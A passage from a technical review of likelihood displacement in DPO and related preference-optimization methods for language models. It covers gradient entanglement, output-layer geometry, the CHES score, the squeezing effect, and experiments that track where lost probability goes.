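|---|---|---|
| Below both squared lengths | Gains | Loses |
| Between $\|g_w\|^2$ and the larger $\|g_l\|^2$ | Loses | Loses more |
| Between $\|g_l\|^2$ and the larger $\|g_w\|^2$ | Gains more | Gains |

The preferred response cannot lose while the dispreferred one gains, because the gap between them grows by $c\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative.

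Displacement occurs only when the gradients of the two responses point in similar directions and the dispreferred response's gradient is longer. If it is 1.25 times as long, the cosine of the angle between them must exceed 0.8, and if it is twice as long, the cosine must exceed 0.5. Yuan and colleagues report that the dispreferred gradient is often longer. SFT on the preferred responses may be one reason, since the gradient of a log probability tends to shrink as the model assigns the text a higher probability.

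Using IPO or SLiC instead of DPO changes $c$ but not the condition. The condition follows from a first-order approximation that holds for any differentiable model, so it describes displacement without explaining why the gradients of two responses would overlap so much. It also does not identify which other responses gain probability.

### One-token responses and the geometry of the output layer

Razin and colleagues trace the overlap to the last stage of the network. A language model turns the text so far into a vector $h$, called the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own vector $W_z$, called its unembedding. The token's score before the softmax is the inner product $\langle W_z, h\rangle$.

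Training on a pair of one-token responses changes both the unembeddings and the hidden state $h$. The unembedding update moves $W_A$ towards $h$ and $W_B$ away from it. This changes the tokens' scores as if they were independent parameters, scaled by $\|h\|^2$, so it always raises the preferred token's probability. Razin and colleagues prove that if $h$ stays fixed during training on one such pair, the preferred token never loses probability.

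The second route changes $h$, which moves in the direction $W_A - W_B$. That changes the score of every token in the vocabulary, each by $\langle W_z, W_A - W_B\rangle$. Adding the two routes together gives

$$\frac{1}{w}\,\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(A) = (1 - \pi_A + \pi_B)\,\|h\|^2 + \langle W_A - \bar W,\; W_A - W_B\rangle$$

where $\bar W$ is the average unembedding, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. The first term is never negative, but the second can be. Theorem 1 of Razin and colleagues breaks the second term down and identifies two sources of displacement. One is a large inner product between $W_A$ and $W_B$, meaning that the model represents the two tokens alike. The other is the presence of likely tokens whose unembeddings point along $W_A - W_B$.

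Their Theorem 2 shows that, among the tokens outside the pair, those with the largest $\langle W_z, W_A - W_B\rangle$ gain the most log probability. When A and B are similar, the subtraction cancels much of what they share. The remaining direction may have little to do with A's meaning, and a token with the opposite meaning can lie along it.

For example, suppose the preferred token is "No" and the dispreferred token is "Never". Only $h$ is trainable, and a fixed bias added to each score sets the starting probabilities. The difference $W_A - W_B$ is $(1, 0)$, so training increases only the first coordinate of $h$.

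| Token | Unembedding | Starting probability | Change in score | Rate of change in log probability | Probability after $h$ moves by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (−1, 1) | 0.6 | −1 | −0.2 | 0.28 |
| Never (dispreferred) | (−2, 1) | 0.2 | −2 | −1.2 | 0.03 |
| Yes (unseen) | (1, 1) | 0.2 | +1 | +1.8 | 0.69 |

Subtracting the average change in score, −0.8, from each token's own change gives the rates (in units of $w$). The first coordinate works like a scale from denial to agreement, with "Never" further towards denial than "No". The quickest way to separate them is therefore to move towards agreement, which favours "Yes" over both. The DPO loss still falls, from 0.693 to 0.644 with $\beta = 0.1$ and the starting model as reference, because the odds of "No" against "Never" rise from 3 to about 8.

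Training the unembeddings too would add $0.6\,\|h\|^2$ to the rate for "No". If the squared length of $h$ were above one third at the start, "No" would initially gain probability. Displacement therefore depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as their directions, and similar tokens do not guarantee it. In real models that Razin and colleagues trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" often did rise sharply.

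Other prompts in the dataset add to the effect. Razin and colleagues extend the analysis to many prompts, each with one pair of one-token responses, and find that the effect of another prompt's pair on this prompt is proportional to the inner product of the two prompts' hidden embeddings. They measured these inner products for three models on one set of prompts, and all were positive. When the inner product is positive, a second pair pushes this prompt's preferred token down in two cases. In the first, that token is the dispreferred token in the second pair. In the second, the second pair contains different tokens, and its preferred token is already more likely than its dispreferred token after this prompt. The second case is the rule for unseen responses under independent scores, applied across prompts.

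### Pairs that differ in one token

Longer responses can interfere with each other even when the tokens that differ behave as intended. In *Smaug*, Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) linked displacement to pairs with a small edit distance, where few changes turn one response into the other. Yuan and colleagues worked out a token-by-token version of the argument under the same assumptions.

Take the responses "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and "It has a negative sentiment based on my judgement", with the first preferred. DPO tries to make "sentiment" more likely after "positive" and less likely after "negative". The two contexts are nearly the same, so the model's shared parameters receive both pushes. The downward push is the stronger one if the model is less sure of "sentiment" after "negative", because a less certain prediction produces a larger gradient. The argument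 assumes that the model is indeed more confident of the shared words after the preferred word than after the dispreferred one. It follows that:

- tokens before the difference do not change;
- the differing token in the preferred response gains;
- the shared tokens after it lose.

The longer the shared ending, the more probability the preferred response loses. Suppose the model gives a shared token a probability of 0.9 after the preferred word and 0.7 after the dispreferred one, with the remaining probability on a single alternative. The two pushes, added to the same scores, lower the token's log probability at a rate of 0.04. If "positive" and "negative" start at 0.5 each, the preferred word's log probability rises at a rate of 1, so 25 such tokens would initially cancel its gain. But a word that starts at 0.5 can gain at most 0.69 in log probability, while the losses on the ending have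 no such limit.

Yuan and colleagues tested the account by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The preferred response gave the right label and the dispreferred response the wrong one. Training made the preferred response more likely when the responses were single tokens, but less likely when a few words followed the label, and a longer ending reduced its probability further. The token-level gradients of "positive" and "negative" opposed each other, while those of identical words were strongly aligned.

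The experiment supports the argument, at least for pairs built to match it. But the argument assumes that the model is surer of the shared words after the preferred word than after the dispreferred one. If the opposite is true, the shared words gain probability. Most preference pairs also differ in far more than one token, and Razin and colleagues found that edit distance predicted displacement poorly on ordinary datasets.

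### Longer responses and the CHES score

Razin and colleagues' Theorem 3 covers responses that can differ in any number of tokens. Each position in a response has its own hidden embedding, but all positions use the same unembeddings, so an unembedding update from one position affects the predictions at all the others. In longer responses, these updates can lower the preferred response's probability, whereas for one-token responses they always raised it, because both tokens followed the same prompt and shared one hidden embedding.

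Let $h^+_k$ be the hidden embedding from which the model predicts token $k$ of the preferred response, and $h^-_{k'}$ its counterpart for token $k'$ of the dispreferred response. The contribution of this route to the preferred response's log probability is proportional to

$$\sum_{k,k'} \alpha^{+}_{k,k'}\,\langle h^+_k, h^+_{k'}\rangle \;-\; \sum_{k,k'} \alpha^{-}_{k,k'}\,\langle h^+_k, h^-_{k'}\rangle$$

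The first sum measures how much the preferred response's tokens reinforce one another. The second measures how much pushing down the dispreferred response also pushes down the preferred one. Comparing the two sums is equivalent to the gradient entanglement comparison between $\|g_w\|^2$ and $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$, restricted to the unembeddings.

Each coefficient $\alpha$ lies between −2 and 2 and compares the prediction errors at two positions. A prediction error is the one-hot vector for the actual next token minus the predicted distribution. If the actual next token is the same at both positions and the model is unsure of it at both, the errors point the same way and $\alpha$ is positive. The edit-distance account describes such a case, where the same token follows two similar contexts.

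Razin and colleagues found that the coefficients are mostly positive across the models and datasets they examined. Setting them all to one and reversing the sign, so that a higher number means more displacement, gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h^+_k,\; \sum_{k'} h^-_{k'} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h^+_k \Big\|^2$$

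Computing the score requires one forward pass per response and no training. The score depends on the model's hidden embeddings, so the same pair can have a high score for one model and a low score for another.

Response length strongly affects the score. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive, so a longer dispreferred response adds more positive terms. If every hidden embedding were the same unit vector, a pair with 10 preferred and 20 dispreferred tokens would score $10 \times 20 - 10^2 = 100$, and swapping the lengths would give −200. A length-normalized version divides the first term by the product of the two lengths and the second by the square of the preferred response's length, which gives zero in both cases. Razin and colleagues use this version to filter training data.

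The score simplifies real training in several ways. The theory behind it treats the hidden embedding of every prefix as a free parameter, so it ignores any interference from the inner layers that prefixes share in a real network. It also assumes gradient flow, or infinitely small steps, and describes the direction of change at one moment rather than the result of a whole run. Setting the coefficients to one discards their sizes and the minority of negative signs. The score also omits the unembedding term from Theorem 1, which still applies to the first token where the responses differ. It is best regarded as a prediction motivated by theory. In Razin and colleagues' tests, it correctly ranked subsets of data by displacement, while edit distance did not.

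### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, examine where the lost probability goes. They start with only the part of DPO that pushes down the dispreferred response $B$. In a model where each response has an independent score, lowering $\log \pi(B)$ also raises the other scores in proportion to their responses' current probabilities, so the most likely responses get the largest increase.

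Normalization turns this into gains for some responses and losses for others. Per unit of push, the log probability of any response $y$ other than B changes by

$$\pi(y) + \pi(B) - \sum_{y'} \pi(y')^2$$

The sum is large when the distribution has a high peak. If B is also unlikely, only responses near the peak gain probability, and the others lose it along with B. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and prove that B always loses probability and that the most likely response other than B always gains it.

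In the next table, C is likely and B is already improbable. The third column shows the result of pushing B down without pushing A up. The last column shows the result of applying both halves of the DPO gradient.

| Response | Probability | Rate with B pushed down | Rate with A also pushed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (preferred) | 0.20 | −0.33 | +0.81 |
| B (dispreferred) | 0.01 | −1.52 | −1.19 |
| C (unseen) | 0.70 | +0.17 | −0.19 |
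| D (unseen) | 0.09 | −0.44 | −0.19 |

With the downward push alone, C gains probability while A, B and D lose it. The result depends heavily on B's starting probability. If A, B, C and D start at 0.10, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.05 instead, pushing B down raises all the others. Ren and Sutherland give this as one reason on-policy data performs better, since a response sampled from the model is less likely to lie in a region where the model already assigns low probability.

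The last column shows the main objection to this account. When DPO also pushes A up, the boosts proportional to probability cancel, and A gains probability. Razin and colleagues conclude that squeezing cannot fully explain displacement, because the preferred response never loses probability in the model used to derive squeezing. Ren and Sutherland accept that the two pushes cancel when they act in the same context, but reply that in long responses the pushes act after different prefixes, where squeezing can still dominate. They leave how the pushes interact to future work.

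That reply requires the two contexts to be similar enough for the downward push to reach the preferred response's predictions, but different enough that the upward push does not cancel the squeezing. Real text may often satisfy this, but nobody has derived displacement from squeezing under that condition.

Ren and Sutherland observed the sharpening expected from squeezing. They trained models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters with DPO and tracked the preferred and dispreferred responses, along with rephrasings of both. Nearly all the tracked responses lost probability. But when they summed the log probabilities of the most likely next token at each position along the preferred response, the total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. After longer SFT, which makes the predictions more peaked, the tracked responses lost probability faster under DPO.

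The rise shows that the model became much more confident in its top choices. It is weaker evidence of which complete responses became more likely, because the model predicts each top token from the preceding text of the preferred response, not from the earlier top tokens. Together, the top tokens may not form a response the model would write.

### Where the accounts agree and where they differ

All four accounts trace displacement to the downward push on the dispreferred response, which spills over onto the preferred one. Gradient entanglement gives the general condition, while the edit-distance argument and the embedding theorems calculate the overlap for particular models. They differ more on which responses gain:

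| Account | When the preferred response loses | What gains |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient entanglement | The two gradients overlap by more than $\|g_w\|^2$ | No prediction |
| Edit distance | The pair shares a long ending after a small difference | Tokens that fit better after the dispreferred wording |
| Embedding geometry | The model represents the two responses alike | For one-token responses, tokens aligned with $W_A - W_B$ |
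| Squeezing | The dispreferred response is already unlikely | Whatever was likeliest |

The entry for edit distance follows from the same calculation as the losses. Where the two responses share a token, the combined update pushes up the alternatives that were more probable after the dispreferred word than after the preferred one.

The last two accounts make different predictions for the "No" and "Never" example. Squeezing alone would raise "No" at a rate of 0.36, because it is the most likely token after "Never" is excluded, and would slightly lower "Yes". The geometry of the unembeddings lowers "No" and raises "Yes". In that account, a token's gain in log probability depends on its direction and not on its initial probability, so an improbable token with the opposite meaning can gain the most. The one-token results support the geometric account, but they do not show what happens in long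 responses. Razin and colleagues derived a formula for the change in any long response, but could not determine in general which kinds of response gain probability, because the signs of the formula's coefficients vary. The squeezing account does make a prediction for long responses, though without a full derivation.

The two effects could also operate together. Ren and Sutherland describe Razin and colleagues' conclusions as consistent with their own, but Razin and colleagues stress that a complete account must include how the hidden embeddings move.

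Theory from 2025 has concentrated on the downward push on dispreferred responses. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", dispreferred responses that the model already considers unlikely. It argues that DPO often fails to reduce the gradient on such responses enough, even when the loss is small. This is plausible because the DPO weight on a pair shrinks slowly. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is still about a quarter of its starting value after the odds of the preferred response against the dispreferred one have grown by a factor of about 500 million. On this view, the problem is the unregulated push, which a different loss could restrain, rather than preference optimization itself.

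*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies a similar analysis to GRPO, an online reinforcement-learning method, and uses a model with free hidden embeddings to identify harmful tokens before an update.

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the upward and downward parts of the DPO gradient and examines the effect of each during training. The upward part did most to move the model towards in-distribution targets. The downward part had no clear effect on those targets, but later in training it shaped behaviour outside the training distribution. The paper suggests that this may help DPO generalize better than SFT. If so, the downward part, which causes displacement, may also produce some of DPO's benefits, and weakening it to reduce displacement could reduce those benefits too.

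## Small experiments in which every response can be tracked

In ordinary training, researchers can measure how the probabilities of the responses in the dataset change, but there are too many responses outside it to track. Four small experiments avoid this problem. Two use invented tasks with at most a few dozen possible responses, and a third limits real language models to one-token answers. In the fourth, the researchers track one likely response that they deliberately left out of the training data.

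### Eight prompts and eight responses

Xu and colleagues built a task with eight prompts and eight responses, where each prompt has a different best response. The policy is a small neural network that takes a prompt's number and outputs a probability for each response. They randomly generated preference pairs consistent with the best responses, covering only some of the possible pairs for each prompt. They then trained one policy with DPO and another with PPO and a learned reward model, and compared all 64 probabilities with those of the reference model.

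DPO raised the probability of some responses that the preference data did not cover. In the example Xu and colleagues highlight, the probability rose from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model similarly scored some uncovered responses too highly, but PPO still gave them low probabilities and learned the best answers.

Their theorem had shown only that such policies are among DPO's solutions, but in this experiment training moved towards one. The responses have no internal structure and the network has no pretraining, so out-of-distribution exploitation does not depend on long text or on anything specific to large language models.

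The increase probably came from weights that the network shares across prompts. If every response to every prompt had its own score, an uncovered response could not gain probability when all responses started out equally likely. The highlighted response started at 0.11, close to an even split of 0.125, and its probability still doubled. In a shared network, training on one prompt can also raise a response's probability for other prompts, and every response here is the best answer to some prompt. The experiment therefore does not rule out interference between prompts as a cause.

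Xu and colleagues credit PPO's success to its KL penalty, but the penalty alone may not explain it. The penalty does little to discourage a response that starts out about as likely as the best one, so PPO may also have succeeded because the reward model ranked the best response above the uncovered ones, even if it scored them too high. Running PPO without the penalty would show how much the penalty contributed.

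### One pair in a small decision tree

Rafailov and colleagues, in their work on overoptimization, used a task with one prompt. The model makes three choices in a row, with three options each time, so it can produce 27 sequences, each like a three-token response from a vocabulary of three. The policy is a recurrent neural network, which applies the same weights at every step.

The experiments began with SFT on three sequences, followed by training on a single preference pair containing two of them. Of the other 25 possible sequences, one had appeared in SFT and 24 had appeared in no training data. The preference training used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

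All three losses moved a large share of the probability to unseen sequences, mostly to a few, and the sequences in the pair could lose much of theirs. The trends were similar at all three values of $\beta$. The DPO results varied between repeated runs, and in one run at $\beta = 0.1$ the preferred sequence kept a substantial share of the probability. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this variation to the many solutions the loss allows.

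The dataset has one prompt and one pair with one label, so these results cannot come from other prompts or from conflicting preferences, which Rafailov and colleagues had used to illustrate their proposition about infinitely many minima. The failure of IPO also fits the analysis of its loss, which does not determine the probabilities of the other 25 sequences.

The two sequences in the pair differ from the first choice onwards. If the model had kept separate scores for every prefix, DPO could only have raised the probability of the preferred sequence, so the drops in that probability must come from the shared weights. The dispreferred sequence was also one of the three SFT sequences, so it was probably quite likely when preference training began. The squeezing effect is strongest when the dispreferred response is already unlikely, so it is a doubtful explanation for the early part of training,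 though it could have contributed later.

The task has no measure of sequence quality, so the experiment cannot show whether the displacement was benign or catastrophic. It also cannot show whether SFT is necessary, because every run began with SFT.

### One prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues tested real language models on one prompt at a time, with single-token responses. They used 1,000 prompts from the public Persona dataset, each of which asks if the model would make a certain statement about whether the end justifies the means.

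Razin and colleagues first ran one pass of SFT on all the prompts. The labels were "No", "Never", "Maybe" or "Perhaps" for statements that endorsed the idea, and "Yes", "Yeah", "Sure", "Certainly" or "Absolutely" for the rest. They then picked one prompt at random and trained on one preference pair for 100 steps, with $\beta = 0.1$. They did this ten times for each pair of tokens, with different prompts, and discarded any run in which the loss rose at any step, which left between five and ten runs for each pair.

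The table below shows the main results. The third column gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps of a run, averaged over runs. The last column gives the average change from the start of training to step 100.

| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Largest fall | Notable gains by tokens with a different meaning | Preferred token at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
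| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None | +0.18 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes | Among the top three gainers in one of eight runs |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None | +0.71 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah | +0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None | Never among the top three gainers |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never | +0.86 |

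The preferred token lost probability in every case. When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went mostly to other forms of the preferred word, such as "yes" in lower case or " Yes" with a space in front, which the models treat as separate tokens. When the two tokens had similar meanings, some of the probability went to words with a different or opposite meaning, as the embedding account predicts.

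The clearest example is OLMo-1B trained to prefer "No" to "Never". After five steps, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average and was among the three biggest gainers in all eight stable runs. But by step 25, " no" with a leading space had gained 0.90, and at step 100 " no" and " No" together had gained 0.84. The displacement was catastrophic early in training but became benign once the model again gave the preferred answer, in a slightly different form.

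The largest fall is measured between any two points in training, not from beginning to end. The formal definition of likelihood displacement compares the beginning with the end, and by that definition four of the six rows show no displacement over the full 100 steps. For "Yes" over "No" on OLMo-1B, judging by the figures, the preferred token's probability started at about 0.09, rose to 0.96 and then fell to 0.27, three times its starting value. For "Sure" over "Yes" on Llama-3-8B, the preferred token's probability fell steeply at some point but had recovered by step 100. Almost any curve that fluctuates will show some fall between two of its points, so this measure cannot be used to establish that a run had no displacement.

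The falls still need explaining. They happened while the loss was decreasing, and some were far too large to be noise. In two of the six rows, the preferred token's probability fell almost to zero.

### Which explanations the one-token runs exclude

Earlier papers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, to having many training examples or long responses, or to the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues designed their runs to remove these factors. With one prompt and one-token responses, there are no other examples or later tokens to interfere in preference training. Limited capacity is also an unlikely cause, since models with one to eight billion parameters had to fit only one comparison, and the largest model had the steepest fall.

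To test the role of SFT, they repeated the runs on base models without SFT. They also ran IPO instead of DPO after the usual SFT. The table lists the largest falls, measured in the same way.

| Model | Pair | DPO without SFT | IPO after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.89 to 0.74 | 0.89 to 0.74 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.98 to 0.85 | 0.88 to 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.86 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.06 |
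| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.46 to 0.36 | 0.62 to 0.59 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.94 to 0.10 | 0.99 to 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.99 to 0.00 | 0.91 to 0.66 |

The preferred token's probability still fell without SFT, but SFT affected the size of the fall and which tokens gained probability. When "No" was preferred over "Never" on OLMo-1B, leaving out SFT reduced the fall from 0.84 to 0.13, and "Yes" was no longer a notable gainer. On Gemma-2B, "Yes" still gained probability without SFT. At step 5 it was among the top three gainers in seven of ten runs, where it had risen by 0.40, but by step 25 it was not in the top three in any run.

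Most of the falls under IPO were small, but this does not show that IPO is safer. Razin and colleagues had to use a learning rate ten times lower for IPO because training was unstable at higher rates. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", IPO produced the same pattern as DPO, but more slowly. The probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.50 by step 25, and that of " no" had risen by 0.94 by step 100.

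These runs show that displacement can occur without the factors proposed as causes in earlier papers, but those factors may still matter in ordinary training, where all of them are usually present.

### A likely response left out of the data

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) separated the two failures in an experiment in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*. They asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, "11 × 12 = ?" and sampled 500 responses. The five most probable correct responses became the preferred set, and five incorrect ones became the dispreferred set. They left the model's most probable response out of both sets. They then trained the model with DPO and tracked the log probability of that response and the average log probability of each set.

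The preferred set gained probability and the dispreferred set lost it, as they are meant to under DPO. But the response left out of the preference pairs also gained probability, even though there was no likelihood displacement on average. This is the "A and C gain" case from the three-response example at the start. Someone who monitored only the preferred and dispreferred responses would have seen nothing wrong.

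Jian and colleagues do not say whether the omitted response was correct, which determines whether its gain was harmful. The gain was useful generalization if the response gave the right answer in different words, but if the response was wrong, DPO reinforced an error the model already tended to make.

The paper presents the result as support for a theorem that probability lost by the dispreferred response goes to either the preferred response or the most likely one. The result is consistent with the theorem, but it is weak evidence that probability goes to the most likely response. The experiment tracked only one response outside the data, so it cannot show whether that response gained more than the untracked ones. The response could also have gained probability because it shares wording with the preferred set, rather than because its initial probability was high.

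In a separate run with the same model, Jian and colleagues measured gradient entanglement directly. The log probability of the preferred response rose slowly at first and then fell, while that of the dispreferred response fell throughout. They also tracked $\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle$, whose sign determines whether a small step raises or lowers the preferred response's log probability. It started positive and later turned negative. The same pair can therefore pass from a normal phase into displacement within one run, so the result depends on when training stops.

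### How well the results carry over to ordinary training

The small response spaces make it possible to see where the probability goes, but they also affect the outcome. With eight responses per prompt, PPO can try every response many times and learn its score. In a real language task, it can sample only a tiny fraction of the possible texts, so its success in Xu and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence of how well it would avoid bad responses in such a task. Small spaces also force any lost probability onto a few alternatives, while in real text it could spread over a huge number of responses, many of them close paraphrases of the preferred one.

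The one-token runs use real vocabularies, but they don't show what a model would write after the first token. If "Yes" becomes more likely as the first token, the model may go on to agree with the statement or qualify its answer in the next few words.

Training on one prompt removes interference from other examples, including any that might correct a drift. In a full dataset, "Yes" may be the preferred token for some prompts and the dispreferred token for others, so these examples push its probability in different directions. Single-prompt runs cannot show whether their combined effect would cancel the drift or add to it.

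Each pair also gets much more training than usual. Razin and colleagues took 100 steps on one pair, whereas in their experiments on ordinary preference datasets they made one pass through the data in batches of 32, so each pair contributed to a single step along with 31 others. The results at step 100 are therefore a poor guide to normal training. The rise of "Yes" by step 5 is a better guide, but even five steps on one pair are far more training than it would get in an ordinary run.

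## Likelihoods measured in ordinary training runs

In 2024, several groups recorded the log probabilities of preferred and dispreferred responses during training on full preference datasets and found that both tend to fall. Razin and colleagues cite six papers that reported this, including *Smaug* by Pal and colleagues and *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* by Pang, Yuan and colleagues. A fall in the probability of preferred responses is a natural concern in mathematical reasoning, where the preferred response is a correct solution and most other texts are not. To prevent it, Pal and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for preferred responses that became less likely than under the reference model, and Pang and colleagues added an SFT term that directly raises the probability of preferred responses.

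### Which pairs cause the fall

Some preference pairs cause much more displacement than others. Razin and colleagues tested whether the CHES score, which compares the model's hidden embeddings of the two responses, can pick out those pairs in advance.

They scored every pair in UltraFeedback and took five subsets of 512 pairs: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They trained the model with DPO on each subset separately and measured the average change, over three runs, in the log probability of that subset's preferred responses. They then repeated the procedure with two other rankings, one by edit distance and one by the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings.

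Ranking the subsets by CHES score exactly matched their order by amount of displacement. Preferred responses gained probability in the lowest-scoring subset and lost a lot in the highest-scoring one. The other two rankings barely predicted displacement. Razin and colleagues found similar results with three models, with IPO in place of DPO, and with AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset.

Preferred responses became more likely in nearly all the subsets chosen by edit distance or last embedding, and the few decreases were small. A typical sample of 512 UltraFeedback pairs therefore does not produce displacement, at least in a short run (one pass in batches of 32 takes only 16 updates). Longer runs on more data may behave differently, since Tajwar and colleagues observed that adding training examples makes displacement worse.

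A longer dispreferred response tends to raise the score, so some of the score's success in the experiment could come from length rather than from similarity. Ranking the pairs by the difference in length alone would be an easy way to check.

### How far the probabilities fall

Cho, Oh and colleagues (*Rethinking DPO*, 2025) measured the combined probability of both responses in a pair, $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_w|x) + \pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big)$. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 passes. Under DPO, the combined probability declined gradually, and the probability of the dispreferred response fell faster than that of the preferred one. They concluded that the model was moving probability to unseen responses.

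That conclusion is arithmetically correct, but two long responses account for a negligible share of the total probability. If their log probabilities are −300 and −310, the log of their summed probabilities is −299.99995, so the combined measure is almost identical to the log probability of the likelier response. Cho and colleagues argue that the fall probably extends to responses with similar wording or meaning, which could account for far more of the probability, but their measure covers only the two responses in the pair.

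The run was also unusual in making 100 passes through 1% of the data. This involves about as many updates as one pass through all of it, but the model sees each pair 100 times. Cho and colleagues chose this set-up to make the training dynamics easy to see, and they ran each configuration once.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, used a more conventional set-up and tracked more than the pair. They first gave each model SFT, then trained it with DPO for five or six passes and measured the changes on held-out data. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH), which contains ranked replies from an AI assistant, Pythia-410M showed these changes in log probability:

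- preferred responses fell by 11.90;
- dispreferred responses fell by 26.35;
- responses unrelated to the pair fell by roughly 25 to 28;
- the model's most likely outputs, which they call the "argmax", rose by 5.85.

A fall of 11.90 in log-likelihood makes a response about 150,000 times less likely, but spread evenly over 80 tokens, it lowers the probability of each token by only 14%. Small changes in token probabilities can therefore look like a collapse in the probability of the whole response.

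A broad set of unrelated responses lost about as much probability as the dispreferred ones, so the lost probability did not spread evenly over everything outside the pair. The rise in the argmax probability fits the squeezing effect. But if Mouiche and Bahi calculated the argmax as Ren and Sutherland did, this rise does not identify a complete response that gained probability.

The size of the fall varied greatly between models. The next table gives the average changes in log probability for three of them. The figures for preferred responses come from HH, and those for dispreferred responses appear to as well.

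| Model | Preferred | Dispreferred | Growth in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | −11.90 | −26.35 | 14.45 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | −6.24 | −10.45 | 4.21 |
| LLaMA-7B | −0.06 | −0.88 | 0.82 |

On UltraFeedback, the log-likelihood of preferred responses fell by 7.33 for Pythia-410M but rose by 1.13 for LLaMA-7B. Mouiche and Bahi conclude that model size alone does not determine displacement, and the results for the two models with 7 billion parameters support this conclusion.

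LLaMA-7B changed little in either direction, which explains part of the difference. Dividing each fall by the growth in the gap gives a fairer comparison. For every unit the gap widened, the likelihood of preferred responses fell by 1.5 units on Qwen1.5-7B, 0.8 on Pythia-410M and 0.07 on LLaMA-7B. By this measure, the larger Qwen model had more displacement than Pythia, and LLaMA-7B still had almost none.

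### A fall from a peak

Some reports of displacement describe a different pattern, in which preferred responses first gain probability and then lose part of the gain. In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained InternVL3, a family of models that process images and text, on about 320,000 preference pairs. Under DPO, the implicit reward of the preferred responses rose early in training, declined after about 1,000 steps and ended near +2, while that of the dispreferred responses ended near −25. Huang and colleagues call this likelihood displacement.

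An average implicit reward of +2 for preferred responses is not likelihood displacement by Razin and colleagues' definition, because displacement measured from the start of training would require a negative reward. Huang and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.1, so this reward means an average log ratio of +20. A typical preferred response was therefore about 500 million times as likely as it had been under the reference model.

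The choice of data may explain why the likelihoods of the preferred responses stayed above their starting values. GPT-4o wrote the preferred responses for image captions and descriptions, and InternVL3 had received SFT but no preference training. Text from another model can start out quite improbable, so its probability has plenty of room to rise.

The later decline could still be worth preventing, since it means further training undid some of what the model had learned about the preferred responses. But as in the one-token experiments, a drop from the peak does not imply that the likelihood fell below its starting value.

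### Why a fall can be expected

The argument that preferred responses should lose probability depends on how closely the reference model already matches them. Let $p$ be the distribution of preferred responses to a prompt. The average log ratio of those responses is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w \sim p}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

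The first term on the right is the mismatch between the preferred responses and the reference model, and the second is their mismatch with the trained model. Preferred responses gain probability on average when training brings the model closer to the distribution of those responses, and the largest possible average gain equals the first term.

SFT on the preferred responses is meant to remove that mismatch. If it succeeds completely, the first term is zero and only the negative forward KL remains, which is the case Rafailov and colleagues described in their work on overoptimization.

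For example, suppose a model writes a good answer half the time and a poor answer otherwise, and raters choose the better of two samples. Three quarters of the preferred responses are then good, and the rest come from pairs in which both answers were poor. SFT on the preferred responses raises the model's share of good answers from 50% to 75%. If preference training then raises it to 95%, the model improves, but likelihood displacement also occurs. The average log probability of the preferred responses falls by about 0.22 because the poor answers among them become much less likely.

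When SFT leaves some mismatch, as Tajwar and colleagues expect of typical pipelines, the likelihood of preferred responses can still rise. The argument therefore explains why a fall is common after SFT on the same responses, but it does not show that a fall is inevitable for every dataset and model. In the example, DPO without SFT could raise the average by up to 0.13.

### Testing the argument against win rates

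Rafailov and colleagues tested whether falling likelihoods go along with worse responses. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of $\beta$. They had GPT-4 compare each model's summaries with the ones in the dataset, then plotted the models' win rates against the square root of minus the average implicit reward of held-out preferred responses. They argue that this quantity approximates the square root of the forward KL.

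The win rate first rose as the preferred responses lost probability, then declined once that probability had fallen past a certain point. The pattern appeared both at the end of one pass through the data and with four earlier checkpoints included. A moderate fall is therefore compatible with better summaries.

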